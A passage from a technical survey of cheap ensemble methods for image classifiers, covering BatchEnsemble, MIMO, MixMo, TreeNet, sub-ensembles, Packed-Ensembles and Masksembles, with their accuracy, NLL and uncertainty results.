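With random signs, the members of a convolutional network differed more than those of the deep ensemble, although each had only a tiny share of the parameters to itself. With values drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, as Zamyatin and colleagues used, they differed less than a third as much as the deep ensemble's members. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues and Blørstad and colleagues found useful members using random signs, while Zamyatin and colleagues did not find them using normal values.

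A plausible mechanism involves a type of unit, used in many networks, that outputs zero when its input is negative and passes it on unchanged when it is positive. Leaving biases aside, a positive factor in s scales such a unit's output but keeps it active for the same images, while a negative factor makes it active for exactly the images on which it was previously inactive. Batch normalisation, which brings each channel to a standard mean and spread, can strengthen this contrast. If each member has its own normalisation, as in the experiments of Fredsgaard and Schmidt, a positive factor just before it cancels out, but a change of sign remains. When the factors are drawn with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, only about 2% start out negative.

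The comparison is flawed because Fredsgaard and Schmidt ended each run when its validation results stopped improving. The runs with normal values ended after 12 to 14 epochs and the run with random signs after about 40, so shorter training may explain part of the gap in error and NLL. It probably does not explain the gap in epistemic uncertainty, because in other runs, where members had different validation sets, training with normal values lasted more than 50 epochs and epistemic uncertainty stayed between 0.011 and 0.017. Those runs were also flawed because information from one member's validation images reached the others through the shared weights.

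Starting values are unlikely to be the whole explanation. With the same standard deviation of 0.5, BatchEnsemble had 30% of the deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty in Fredsgaard and Schmidt's tests but only about 5% in Zamyatin and colleagues' clean tests. How the members receive training examples could contribute, since Zamyatin and colleagues gave all members the same images at each step. In TabM, though, Gorishniy and colleagues found that using the same batches for all members reduced performance only a little on average.

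Larger differences between members also don't guarantee a better ensemble. The random-sign version had higher epistemic uncertainty than the deep ensemble, but also a higher error rate and NLL. Anyone using BatchEnsemble should still check how the software initializes the vectors. Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite a report that describes a very large image model's initial values as random signs when they were drawn from a normal distribution.

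Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested only on uncorrupted images. It would be easy to repeat the severity 5 test of Zamyatin and colleagues with random signs, which would show whether the epistemic uncertainty rises from 0.008 towards the deep ensemble's 0.176 and whether the NLL falls at the same time.

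## How can one network with several inputs and outputs (MIMO) act as an ensemble in a single pass?

BatchEnsemble stores one set of weights but still runs each image through the network once per member. MIMO (multi-input multi-output) needs only one run for all members. Pruning can remove 70–80% of a trained network's connections without harming its accuracy, so Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* that one network should have room for three or four members. MIMO trains these members side by side in the same layers, without assigning units to members in advance.

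### Several images in, several predictions out

A MIMO network with M members differs from an ordinary classifier only in its first and last layers. The first layer takes M images stacked together instead of one. M output layers, called heads, replace the last layer, and each makes its own prediction from the last hidden layer.

In training, M images drawn independently of each other enter together, for example a ship, a frog and a truck. The first head has to classify the ship, the second the frog and the third the truck. The loss adds up the heads' negative log-likelihoods:

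$$L_M(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\ln p_\theta(y_m\mid x_1,\dots,x_M)\right]+R(\theta)$$

where θ stands for all the weights and R is a penalty on large weights. Havasi and colleagues point out that this is also the loss of one ordinary network whose training examples happen to be groups of M images with M labels.

At test time, all M inputs are the same image x, and the heads' predictions are averaged, as in a deep ensemble.

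The main test network was ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of filters. MIMO raised its parameter count from 36.479 million to 36.492 million. Most of the increase is in the heads. For CIFAR-10, each extra head needs 6,410 parameters (640 features times ten classes, plus ten biases), while each extra image needs 432 more weights in the first layer. Two extra heads and two extra images therefore add 13,684 parameters. Prediction took 0.639 milliseconds per image with MIMO, compared with 0.632 for the single network and 2.536 for a deep ensemble of four.

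Ramé, Sun and Cord (2021), in *MixMo*, describe the first layer in a way that makes the method easier to understand. Stacking the images and applying one layer is the same as giving each image its own weights A and adding the results:

$$h=A_1x_1+A_2x_2+\dots+A_Mx_M$$

At test time all the images are the same, so this becomes h = (A₁ + … + A_M)x, which is an ordinary first layer. The MIMO network is then a standard network with several heads, and any differences between its members must come from training.

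### Why different images keep the members apart

A plain multi-head network has the same structure, but all its heads receive the same image and label during training. A feature that helps one head helps the others equally, so they all learn to rely on the same features and make almost the same predictions.

When the inputs are different images, sharing a feature between heads is a disadvantage. Suppose a hidden unit responds to wings in either of two images. The first head can't use it to tell whether the first image contains wings, because the unit is also active when only the second does. The images are independent, so the second carries no information about the first one's label and only adds noise. The loss falls if each unit responds to a single image and each head uses only the units for its own image. *Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures* (Sun, Ramé and colleagues,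 2022) gives the same explanation, that a feature used by two heads would have to describe two unrelated images at once.

The groups of units make different predictions for the same reasons as the members of a deep ensemble do. Using separate units does not guarantee this, since two groups could compute the same function.

### Evidence for separate members

Havasi and colleagues first examined a small three-member network with three convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured test accuracy across a slice of weight space that contains all three members. The MIMO members lay in three separate regions of high accuracy and often made different predictions. The heads of a plain multi-head network all lay in one region and were practically equivalent.

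This contrast is less informative than it seems because the slice varied the first and last layers for MIMO but only the last layer for the multi-head network. With the earlier layers fixed, the NLL is a convex function of the last layer's weights and cannot have separate valleys. The multi-head result was therefore to be expected, but the finding that MIMO's members ended up in separate regions is informative.

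The second test assigns hidden units to members. For a unit with value a before its activation function, and for two images, one keeps the second image fixed, varies the first, and calculates how much a varies. Averaging over many choices of the second image gives

$$V_1(a)=\mathbb{E}_{x_2}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{x_1}\,a(x_1,x_2)\right]$$

V₂ is the same with the images swapped. If only the first member uses a unit, V₁ is positive and V₂ is close to zero. If two members share the unit, both are positive. In ResNet-28-10, almost all of the 8,190 values depended on only one of the images, whether the network had two members or three.

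Ramé and colleagues found the same separation in the first layer of their network on CIFAR-100. That layer had 16 filters for each image. Each filter had sizeable weights for one image and near-zero weights for the other, so the two images entered through different channels.

The third test compared how much each method's members disagreed, using ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The plain multi-head network's members hardly ever disagreed. The members of TreeNet, which share only their early layers, and those of BatchEnsemble disagreed more, but their predictions were still clearly correlated. MIMO's members disagreed about as much as separately trained networks.

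Ramé and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100 with a different measure. They divided the number of test images that exactly one of two members gets wrong by the number that both get wrong. The ratio was about 0.77 for MIMO and 0.76 for a deep ensemble. The claim that members are independent seems well supported for this wide network, though independent members can still be weaker than full networks.

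### How many members fit

Havasi and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simple regression task, in which a network with two small hidden layers learns a noisy curve from 64 points. If f̂ is the ensemble's prediction after training on one such set of points, and f̄ is its average over many sets, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f-y)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar f-y)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar f-\hat f)^2\right]$$

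The squared bias rose slightly as the number of members increased from one to five, because each member had a smaller share of the network. Averaging cancels some of the members' individual errors, so the variance fell by more than the squared bias rose, and the total error went down.

In ResNet-28-10, individual members performed steadily worse as their number grew, and the ensemble performed best with two to four. Accuracy peaked with fewer members than log-likelihood did. Havasi and colleagues chose three members for both CIFAR datasets.

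Stronger penalties on large weights, which limit the network's usable capacity, harmed MIMO more than the single network, especially when MIMO had many members. This is consistent with the members competing for that capacity.

Sun and colleagues explain why the network's capacity runs out so quickly. If the units of each layer split into M separate groups, the weights between different groups are useless. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, two members would each have 256 inputs and 256 outputs, or 65,536 weights, which is a quarter of the total. The remaining half of the layer's weights connect one member's units to the other's, so they serve no purpose. With three members, each gets a ninth of the weights, and with four, a sixteenth.

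By this reasoning, a MIMO network with two members should perform like two separate networks of half the width. The results of Ramé and colleagues on CIFAR-100 allow a check, although they did not present them for this purpose. The NLLs are those after temperature scaling:

| Ensemble of two | Parameters (million) | Member accuracy (%) | Ensemble accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO, full width | 36.6 | 79.8 | 82.4 | 0.688 |
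| Separate networks, half width | 18.3 | 79.8 | 82.2 | 0.693 |
| Separate networks, full width | 73.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 0.664 |

The first two rows are almost the same. With three members, accuracy per member fell to 77.7%, close to the 78.0% of a single network with three tenths of the full width. MIMO had twice as many training steps, so the comparison is not perfectly fair, but it supports the view that MIMO is a thin ensemble (one with narrower members) inside a larger network. It also suggests that about half of the stored weights contribute little.

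A wide network has room for more than one member because a single model leaves many of its filters inactive. Ramé and colleagues counted a filter as active if the sum of its absolute weights was at least 40% of the largest in its layer. In a single network of full width, 71.5% of filters were active. At a fifth of that width, 97.8% were active, which left few for a second member. They also tested Linear-MixMo, which differs from MIMO only in mixing the two images in random proportions. It raised accuracy from 81.6% to 83.1% at full width but lowered it from 76.4% to 75.8% at a fifth of the width. At the smaller width, the NLL after temperature scaling still improved from 0.921 to 0.841.

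### Repeating images

ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet, was too small to fit two independent members on that dataset. Havasi and colleagues therefore gave up some independence by making the second training image a copy of the first with probability ρ and a separate random draw otherwise. Each head still trains on the same overall distribution of images, but the repeated images encourage the heads to share features. The members are fully independent at ρ = 0. As ρ approaches 1, the method becomes a plain multi-head network and the benefit of averaging disappears.

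The best compromise was ρ = 0.6. On ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy rose from 76.1% for the single network to 77.5% for MIMO, and the NLL fell from 0.943 to 0.887. A deep ensemble of four had the same accuracy as MIMO and an NLL of 0.877. However, its members trained for 90 epochs, while MIMO trained for 150 and used each image twice per batch. A ResNet-50 with twice as many filters gained less from repetition, which again suggests that the standard-width network lacks capacity.

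Repeating inputs makes the heads less independent. With independent images, a head that used only the other head's image would be right about once in a thousand times on ImageNet, by chance. With ρ = 0.6, a head that recognized that image perfectly would give the right label about 60% of the time. The method depends on training each head to ignore the other's image, and repetition makes that pressure much weaker. Ramé and colleagues write that repeating inputs drastically reduces diversity. Havasi and colleagues tested separation and disagreement only on CIFAR-10 without repetition, so their results do not show that the ImageNet members were independent.

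Batch repetition is a different technique, which keeps the heads' inputs independent. Each image appears several times in a batch, each time with a different partner. A head's prediction for an image depends somewhat on the images that enter with it, so averaging over several partners makes the weight updates less noisy. Havasi and colleagues used four repetitions on CIFAR and two on ImageNet, and report a slight improvement, though repetition also lengthens training. In the CIFAR-100 tests of Ramé and colleagues, going from two repetitions to four raised MIMO's accuracy from 82.4% to 83.1% and lowered its NLL from 0.688 to 0.661, which made it about level with a deep ensemble of two full networks.

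### Results on other networks

Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu (2021), in *Ex uno plures*, tested MIMO on smaller networks, with two members and four batch repetitions. Besides CIFAR, they used CUB-200, a small set of photographs of 200 bird species, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels. The first two rows below come from Havasi and colleagues and the others from Zhang and colleagues, all on ordinary test images:

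| Network and dataset | Single network, accuracy (%) | MIMO, accuracy (%) | Deep ensemble, accuracy (%) | Retained share, accuracy | Retained share, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 67% | 80% |
| ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 82.7 | 76% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 62% | 75% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 76.7 | 22% | 53% |
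| ResNet-50, CUB-200 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 35% | 72% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 56.3 | 54.0 | 61.4 | −45% | 49% |

MIMO keeps much less of a deep ensemble's accuracy gain when the network is small for its task, and on Tiny ImageNet it was less accurate than a single network. Part of the drop arises because Zhang and colleagues compared MIMO with deep ensembles of five members, while Havasi and colleagues used four. The gain in NLL shrinks less, but nobody fitted temperatures here, so some of it may only reflect lower confidence.

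The calibration results are less consistent. Havasi and colleagues report that MIMO lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.086 to 0.022. Zhang and colleagues also found an improvement with ResNet-18, from 0.141 to 0.066. But when Ramé and colleagues ran MIMO with two members on ResNet-28-10, its ECE was 0.063 or 0.076, depending on the number of batch repetitions, compared with 0.065 for the single network. They trained longer and with smaller batches than Havasi and colleagues, and they warn that ECE depended on such details.

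ResNet-18 was already clearly less accurate with three members. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the members stop being independent, because nothing in MIMO's loss explicitly requires independence and a larger stack of unrelated images is harder to separate. They did not measure independence, though, and limited network capacity would produce the same decline. Evidence from Sun and colleagues favours the capacity explanation. In a ResNet with a fifth of the full width, a method of this type performed badly even though its two heads shared less than 5% of their features.

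Zhang and colleagues' own method fits more members into a small network by assigning each individual weight to one of several members and training the members one after another. With five members, each has a fifth of the weights, whereas dividing the units into five separate groups would leave each with a twenty-fifth. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the method reached 76.3% accuracy, close to the deep ensemble's 76.7%, and 77.7% when the members also shared a fixed random output layer. However, each member needs a separate pass, so the method loses MIMO's main advantage.

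MIMO also did poorly in an industrial test. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, compared cheap ensembles on computer-generated images of 17 machine parts. They used a single score to measure how well members agreed on familiar parts and differed on unknown ones. BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble in accuracy and uncertainty. MIMO and snapshot ensembles did worse, with either lower accuracy or a poor score. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Havasi and colleagues, MIMO's members differed more than BatchEnsemble's, so how the two methods rank evidently depends on the network and the data.

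### Mixing patches instead of adding images

Ramé and colleagues tried to improve the members by changing how the images combine. MIMO adds the two encoded images, so every position in the result contains both. Their main variant, Cut-MixMo, pastes a rectangular patch of one encoded image onto the other in about half of the training steps. Each head must then recognise its image from the visible part, and the two heads receive information from different places. Since one image may be mostly hidden, the loss weights each head by how much of its image is visible. At test time the network adds the encodings, as in MIMO.

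Patches made the members stronger and more different from each other. The ratio of separate to shared errors rose from 0.77 to about 0.85. With four batch repetitions on CIFAR-100, the patch method reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for MIMO and 83.2% for a deep ensemble of two networks.

Much of this advantage comes from the patches themselves. CutMix, an established technique that pastes patches between training images, raised a single network to 84.1% and a deep ensemble of two to 85.7%. Combining Cut-MixMo with CutMix gave 85.8%, so the two methods are nearly equal in accuracy when both use CutMix, which is the fair comparison. The combination still had a better NLL after temperature scaling than the deep ensemble with CutMix (0.524 against 0.571), with about half the parameters. It also gave the best accuracy, 71.1%, in a small comparison on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, when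 Cut-MixMo was trained with an augmentation technique designed for such images.

Patches did not remove the capacity limit. Going from two members to three lowered each member's accuracy from 82.3% to 79.5%, and the ensemble's accuracy fell too. On Tiny ImageNet, Cut-MixMo with an 18-layer network of normal width reached 64.4%, compared with 65.5% for two separate networks. With three times the width, it reached 70.2%, compared with 69.7% for four separate networks of that width.

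### Can the members share features and still differ?

Two members that never share a feature have to learn everything twice, including the simple edge and colour detectors that any image classifier needs. Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this duplication with MixShare, which builds on Cut-MixMo, where each position in the final layers belongs mainly to one of the images. MixShare gives each head only the features at its own image's positions, a step they call unmixing. A single feature can then describe both images, each at its own positions.

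Unmixing alone made training unstable, because the same feature could stand for horizontal edges in one image and vertical edges in the other. Starting both images' first-layer weights at the same values solved this problem but created another. On CIFAR-100, with two networks narrower than ResNet-28-10, the results were these:

| Method | One fifth width: ensemble accuracy (%) | One fifth width: member accuracy (%) | Half width: ensemble accuracy (%) | Half width: member accuracy (%) |
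|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-MixMo | 74.8 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 79.4 |
| Unmixing, same starting values | 79.0 | 79.0 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| MixShare, unmixing phased out | 79.0 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 81.6 |

In the second row, the heads shared over 99% of their features and had become identical, so averaging them had no effect. The result was still better than the ensemble of separate members, by more than four points in the narrower network, which needed a single strong predictor. Phasing out the unmixing during the first 100 epochs made the heads differ again, but this brought no further gain at one fifth of the width and only 0.3 points at half the width, which is within the variation between runs.

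These results show that the pressure that keeps MIMO's members independent also prevents them from sharing useful features. Without that pressure, the members can become identical. Sun and colleagues report only accuracy, so the partly separate members might still give better uncertainty estimates than the identical ones.

### Several inputs for speed

Later work on transformers has mainly used the multi-input idea to increase speed. *MIMONets* (2023) combines each input with its own key, a long vector that moves the input into a separate part of the network's feature space, so that several inputs can pass through a convolutional network or a transformer together with little interference. *RevMUX* (2024) processes several inputs to a language model in one pass and then separates the outputs. Both methods process different inputs when the model is in use, so there are no repeated predictions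 for the same input to average. This work supports the claim that one network can handle several inputs at once, but it doesn't test whether MIMO members in a transformer would make usefully different errors.

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related design to reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions lead to rewards. It uses the design to estimate uncertainty when learning from recorded data. The paper still lists the difficulty of fitting more than two members as a known problem of MIMO, and concludes that the shared layers need special care.

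## What happens when members share early layers or divide up the width of one network?

BatchEnsemble and MIMO spread every member across the whole network. Other designs have the members share only the early layers, or give each member its own part of the network's width in every layer. Sharing layers makes the members share errors, while dividing the width makes each member weaker.

### From separate heads to separate branches

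Members share the most in a multi-head network, and in tests by Havasi and colleagues they hardly ever disagreed. Members of the TreeNet in those tests disagreed more. Each had its own copy of the network's last residual group as well as its own output layer.

*Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2019) describes an ensemble whose members share a trunk T, which extracts features, but have separate task layers K, which turn those features into a prediction. The designer chooses how many of the last layers to copy, trains the whole network once, and freezes the trunk. The designer then trains more copies of the task layers on the full training set, each from a new random start. The trunk runs once per image, and the ensemble averages the predictions K_m(T(x)) of its M members.

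If the task layers account for a fraction q of a network's computation, M members need 1 + (M − 1)q times the computation of one network. The saving over a deep ensemble is therefore at most a factor of 1/q, and copying more layers reduces that saving.

Copying more layers also brings the sub-ensemble closer to the deep ensemble in performance. Valdenegro-Toro tested four versions on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The error rose as the number of copied layers fell, but the two versions with the most had nearly the same NLL as the deep ensemble. With a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the sub-ensemble's error was about 2% higher than the deep ensemble's, and its NLL was only slightly higher.

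The gap was clearer on unfamiliar images. Valdenegro-Toro tested the house-number models on CIFAR-10 images, using the entropy of the averaged prediction to distinguish them from house-number images. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. With five members, the sub-ensemble reached 0.957 and the deep ensemble 0.986. Even with 15 members, the sub-ensemble reached only 0.973. However, with one member the values were 0.655 and 0.787, even though both methods are then just an ordinary network, so single runs evidently vary a lot.

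*Multi-Loss Sub-Ensembles for Accurate Classification with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) builds on this design by proposing a different loss function for each copy of the task layers. The copies then differ in their training objectives as well as their random starting weights.

### Where should the branches begin?

TreeNet, which Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, has the same tree shape but trains all branches together. The shared layers receive the combined updates of all the branches. Lee and colleagues moved the branching point through a network similar to AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. With five members, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was as follows:

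| Shared layers | Accuracy (%) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| None (deep ensemble) | 59.47 | 100% |
| First convolutional layer | 59.62 | 106% |
| First two | 59.32 | 94% |
| First three | 58.39 | 60% |
| First four | 57.73 | 35% |
| All five | 55.25 | −57% |
| Everything (single network) | 56.79 | 0% |

Sharing one or two layers made no clear difference, since the deep ensemble's accuracy varied by about 0.45 points between runs. Sharing more layers quickly removed the benefit of ensembling. With all five convolutional layers shared, the ensemble was less accurate than a single network, even though its members still had separate fully connected layers, which contain most of this network's weights. The number of separate weights is therefore a poor guide to how much of the benefit an ensemble keeps.

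The results were different with another architecture, Network in Network. An ensemble of four separate networks reached 64.1%, compared with 58.9% for one network, and every TreeNet reached between 65.5% and 65.7%, including one that shared the first six layers. Lee and colleagues report that individual branches were two to three points more accurate than separately trained networks, and suggest that updates from several branches improve the shared features. They say the branches were more accurate at every branching point, but that is hard to reconcile with the 55.25% above, so the claim probably applies only to Network in Network.

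Stronger branches can hide a loss of diversity. Averaging raised the accuracy of separate networks by 5.2 points, but it raised that of the branches by only about four points if they began at about 61% to 62%. The TreeNets were better overall because their members were more accurate, but those members apparently differed less from one another. Lee and colleagues did not test shifted data, where differences between members may matter more.

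Their other experiments show how the loss affects diversity. Because an ensemble averages its members' outputs, it seems natural to train it on the loss ℓ of the average. If x_i is the output of member i and μ is the mean of all M outputs, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{M}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu}$$

When members are trained on the loss of their averaged output, each receives the same correction, whether it was right or wrong. On CIFAR-10, four members trained with separate losses reached 80.7% accuracy. Training on the loss of their averaged scores gave 79.3%, and using averaged probabilities instead gave 77.1%, the same as a single network. Lee and colleagues attribute part of this last drop to numerical instability.

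Too much diversity also reduces accuracy. When only the member with the lowest loss learned from each example, the members specialised in different classes. At least one of the four was right on 93.1% of the test images, compared with 89.8% for an ordinary ensemble, but the averaged prediction was right on only 28.4%.

### Why errors in shared features reach every member

Suppose that fog changes a photograph of a ship so much that the trunk produces the same features as it does for an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane. For every member m,

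$$K_m(T(x_{\text{foggy ship}}))=K_m(T(x_{\text{aeroplane}}))$$

All members then predict an aeroplane, with as much confidence and as little epistemic uncertainty as for a real one. Adding members does not help, because the shared layers have already discarded the information that could have separated the two images. In a deep ensemble, the fog would have to cause the same error in several separately trained trunks.

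Features rarely coincide exactly, but partly shared errors have a similar effect. If each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation c, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{M}\right)$$

Adding members reduces only the second term. With c = 0.2, averaging four members lowers the variance by 60%. With c = 0.8, four members lower it by 15%, and no number of members can lower it by more than 20%.

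Valdenegro-Toro found signs of these shared errors on ordinary test images. Over ten runs, a sub-ensemble's error and NLL closely followed those of the network that supplied its trunk. Even with a shared trunk, the task layers can respond differently to features unlike any in training, which would explain why the sub-ensemble's entropy rose on unfamiliar images. Shift does the most harm when it turns the features of one class into typical features of another.

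### Packed-Ensembles: separate members inside one network

Ensemble members share no features when they divide a network by width. In an ordinary convolutional layer, every output channel depends on all input channels. A grouped convolution splits the channels into groups, and each output channel depends only on the input channels in its own group. In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022) assign one group to each member and keep the groups separate through every layer, so neither features nor gradients pass between members.

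All members receive the same image, so the first layer can be an ordinary convolution whose output channels are divided among the members. The last layer outputs one prediction per member, so a single forward pass produces the whole ensemble's predictions.

Three numbers define a packed ensemble:

- **M** is the number of members.
- **α**, the width factor, is the total number of channels relative to the original network. Each member has α/M of the original width.
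- **γ**, the subgroup factor, is the number of groups within each member. A value of 2 splits a member's own convolutions in half to save more weights.

Suppose a layer of the original network has C_in input channels, C_out output channels and filters of s by s weights. It needs C_in C_out s² weights. A member of the packed ensemble has αC_in/M inputs and αC_out/M outputs, and its subgroups divide the number of connections by γ. All M members together need

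$$M\cdot\frac{\alpha C_{\text{in}}}{M}\cdot\frac{\alpha C_{\text{out}}}{M}\cdot\frac{s^2}{\gamma}=\frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma}\,C_{\text{in}}C_{\text{out}}s^2$$

The packed ensemble thus has α²/(Mγ) times as many weights as one network. For a layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 by 3 filters, one network has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights. With M = 4, α = 2 and γ = 1, each member has 128 input and 128 output channels and 128 × 128 × 9 = 147,456 weights, so the four members together also have 589,824. Whenever γ = 1, α = √M gives the same number of weights as one network, and α = M gives a deep ensemble with full-width members. In the example, the total channel count still doubles, and so does the memory for intermediate results.

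A packed ensemble has an advantage over MIMO because it omits the weights between members, which are useless in MIMO when its members are separate. It uses the saved storage to give each of four members half of the original width instead of a quarter. With γ = 1, a packed ensemble is a thin ensemble that runs as one network.

Laurent and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 to rule out that grouping itself improves the predictions. This network uses grouped convolutions but mixes the groups again within each block. It reached 90.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for a packed ensemble of similar size. But an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 95.1% in the same study, so the ResNeXt was probably trained poorly, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of grouping.

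### How much packing keeps on familiar data

Laurent and colleagues compared packed and deep ensembles of four members, averaging over five runs. These are the results on ordinary test images with α = γ = 2:

| Network and dataset | Single network, NLL | Packed, NLL | Deep ensemble, NLL | Retained share, NLL | Retained share, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.178 | 0.156 | 73% | 27% |
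| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 99% | 89% |
| ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.143 | 118% | 200% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.016 | 0.858 | 0.800 | 73% | 42% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.905 | 0.703 | 0.713 | 105% | 112% |

For these settings, the formula gives half as many weights as one network. The actual count was 53% to 74% of one network's, because Laurent and colleagues left some layers without subgroups and kept at least 64 channels in each group.

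A retained share above 100% is surprising because the packed members are narrower than those of the deep ensemble. An ablation on CIFAR-100 suggests that the training procedure is part of the reason. When Laurent and colleagues gave the packed members full width (α = 4), accuracy was 81.8% to 82.4%, depending on γ. The separately trained deep ensemble reached only 80.9%, although its members were at least as large. One difference is that Laurent and colleagues chose the best epoch for the packed ensemble as a whole, but separately for each network in the deep ensemble. If the full-width packed ensembles are used as the reference instead, the accuracy share for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 falls from 112% to about 70–85%.

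They also trained a packed ensemble without any randomness, so all its members were identical and its accuracy was that of one narrow member. On CIFAR-100 this was 77.6% for ResNet-50, 0.7 points below the full-width network, and 71.7% for ResNet-18, 3.4 points below. Averaging different members added about 3.5 points for ResNet-50 and 4.6 for ResNet-18. ResNet-18 gained more from averaging, but most of that gain offset the lower accuracy of its narrow members.

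Very little randomness was enough to make the members differ. The ResNet-50 members reached an epistemic uncertainty of 0.151 on CIFAR-100 when they had the same starting weights and batches but used GPU algorithms that can round differently from run to run, compared with 0.152 when their starting weights differed. Small differences can evidently grow when each member has its own weights, but BatchEnsemble's members remained similar unless their vectors started far apart.

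The packed ensemble also recognised images as unfamiliar about as well as the deep ensemble when the network was large enough. For ResNet-50 models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.919 for the single network, 0.952 for the packed ensemble and 0.947 for the deep ensemble. For ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 0.795, 0.798 and 0.824 in the same order, so the packed ensemble had almost none of the deep ensemble's gain. On most of the nine small regression tasks, packed and deep ensembles had similar errors and NLLs.

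On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-28-10, the packed ensemble had an NLL of 0.678, compared with 0.903 for the deep ensemble and 0.963 for the single network. This lead is weak evidence that packed members are better, because the deep ensemble was probably underconfident. Its ECE was 0.229, worse than the single network's 0.156. Laurent and colleagues trained this architecture with blended images and softened labels, which tend to make predictions less confident, and averaging lowers confidence further. Temperature scaling might have corrected the underconfidence, but they did not fit temperatures.

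### How much packing keeps under shift

Laurent and colleagues found that packed ensembles had the highest accuracy and lowest ECE of the methods they compared on CIFAR-100-C. They published these results only as plots, so one cannot calculate a retained share.

They give figures for ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The tests used ResNet-50 and a version with about 15 times as many weights, ResNet-50x4:

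| Network and measure | Single network | Packed | Deep ensemble | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, NLL | 5.187 | 4.978 | 4.879 | 68% |
| ResNet-50, ECE | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 94% |
| ResNet-50x4, accuracy (%) | 26.0 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 27% |
| ResNet-50x4, NLL | 5.190 | 4.848 | 4.789 | 85% |
| ResNet-50x4, ECE | 0.172 | 0.075 | 0.105 | 145% |

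The packed ensemble kept most of the improvement in NLL and ECE but only about a quarter of the improvement in accuracy. Laurent and colleagues conclude that packing improves uncertainty under shift on ImageNet compared with deep ensembles. Their results support this only for ECE on the larger network, and the deep ensemble had better accuracy and NLL in both cases.

The two packed ensembles also differ in size relative to a single network. For ResNet-50, Laurent and colleagues used α = 3 to make the members strong enough, which raised the number of weights from 25.6 million to 59.1 million. The packed ResNet-50x4 had 392 million weights, close to the single network's 384 million, so its results are the better test of what packing achieves with about as many weights as one network.

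The packed ensemble was clearly better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. With ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.882 on photographs of textures, compared with 0.834 for the deep ensemble. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a classifier mistakes them for ImageNet classes, the packed ensemble reached 0.684 and the deep ensemble 0.525. Both ensembles used epistemic uncertainty as the score. The single network's values, 0.809 and 0.508, came from its top probability, so they are not directly comparable.

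A packed ensemble can be slower than a single network with the same number of weights, because GPUs run grouped convolutions inefficiently. In 16-bit arithmetic, a packed ResNet-50 took 2.3 times as long to train as one network and processed 60% as many test images per second. In 32-bit arithmetic, it took 180 seconds per training epoch, compared with 145 for four separate networks.

There is little independent confirmation so far. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) describes tutorials that build a packed ensemble for CIFAR-10 and compare one with a deep ensemble on MNIST, but Laurent and colleagues released their own code through this software library. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) is a better check because it promotes a rival method. It calls Packed-Ensembles the most competitive of the related methods and acknowledges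 their efficiency and independent members. It also points out that adding members requires either widening the network or weakening each member, and that packing does not work with an already trained network.

### Masksembles: members that partly overlap

Members can also share only some of their channels. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) does this with masks, which are lists of zeros and ones that switch channels off or leave them on. Dropout draws a new mask at every training step, so each unit has to work alongside any other unit, which Durasov and colleagues think makes the predictions uniform. Masksembles instead gives each member one fixed mask. Each training example uses one of these masks, and a prediction averages the outputs of one pass per mask.

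To create the masks, one chooses the number of channels K that each member keeps and a scale S. Each mask has K ones in random positions among KS places, and the algorithm then removes places that no mask uses. Two masks have about K/S ones in common, and 2K − K/S places hold a one in at least one of them. The overlap, the first number divided by the second, is therefore about

$$\frac{K/S}{2K-K/S}=\frac{1}{2S-1}$$

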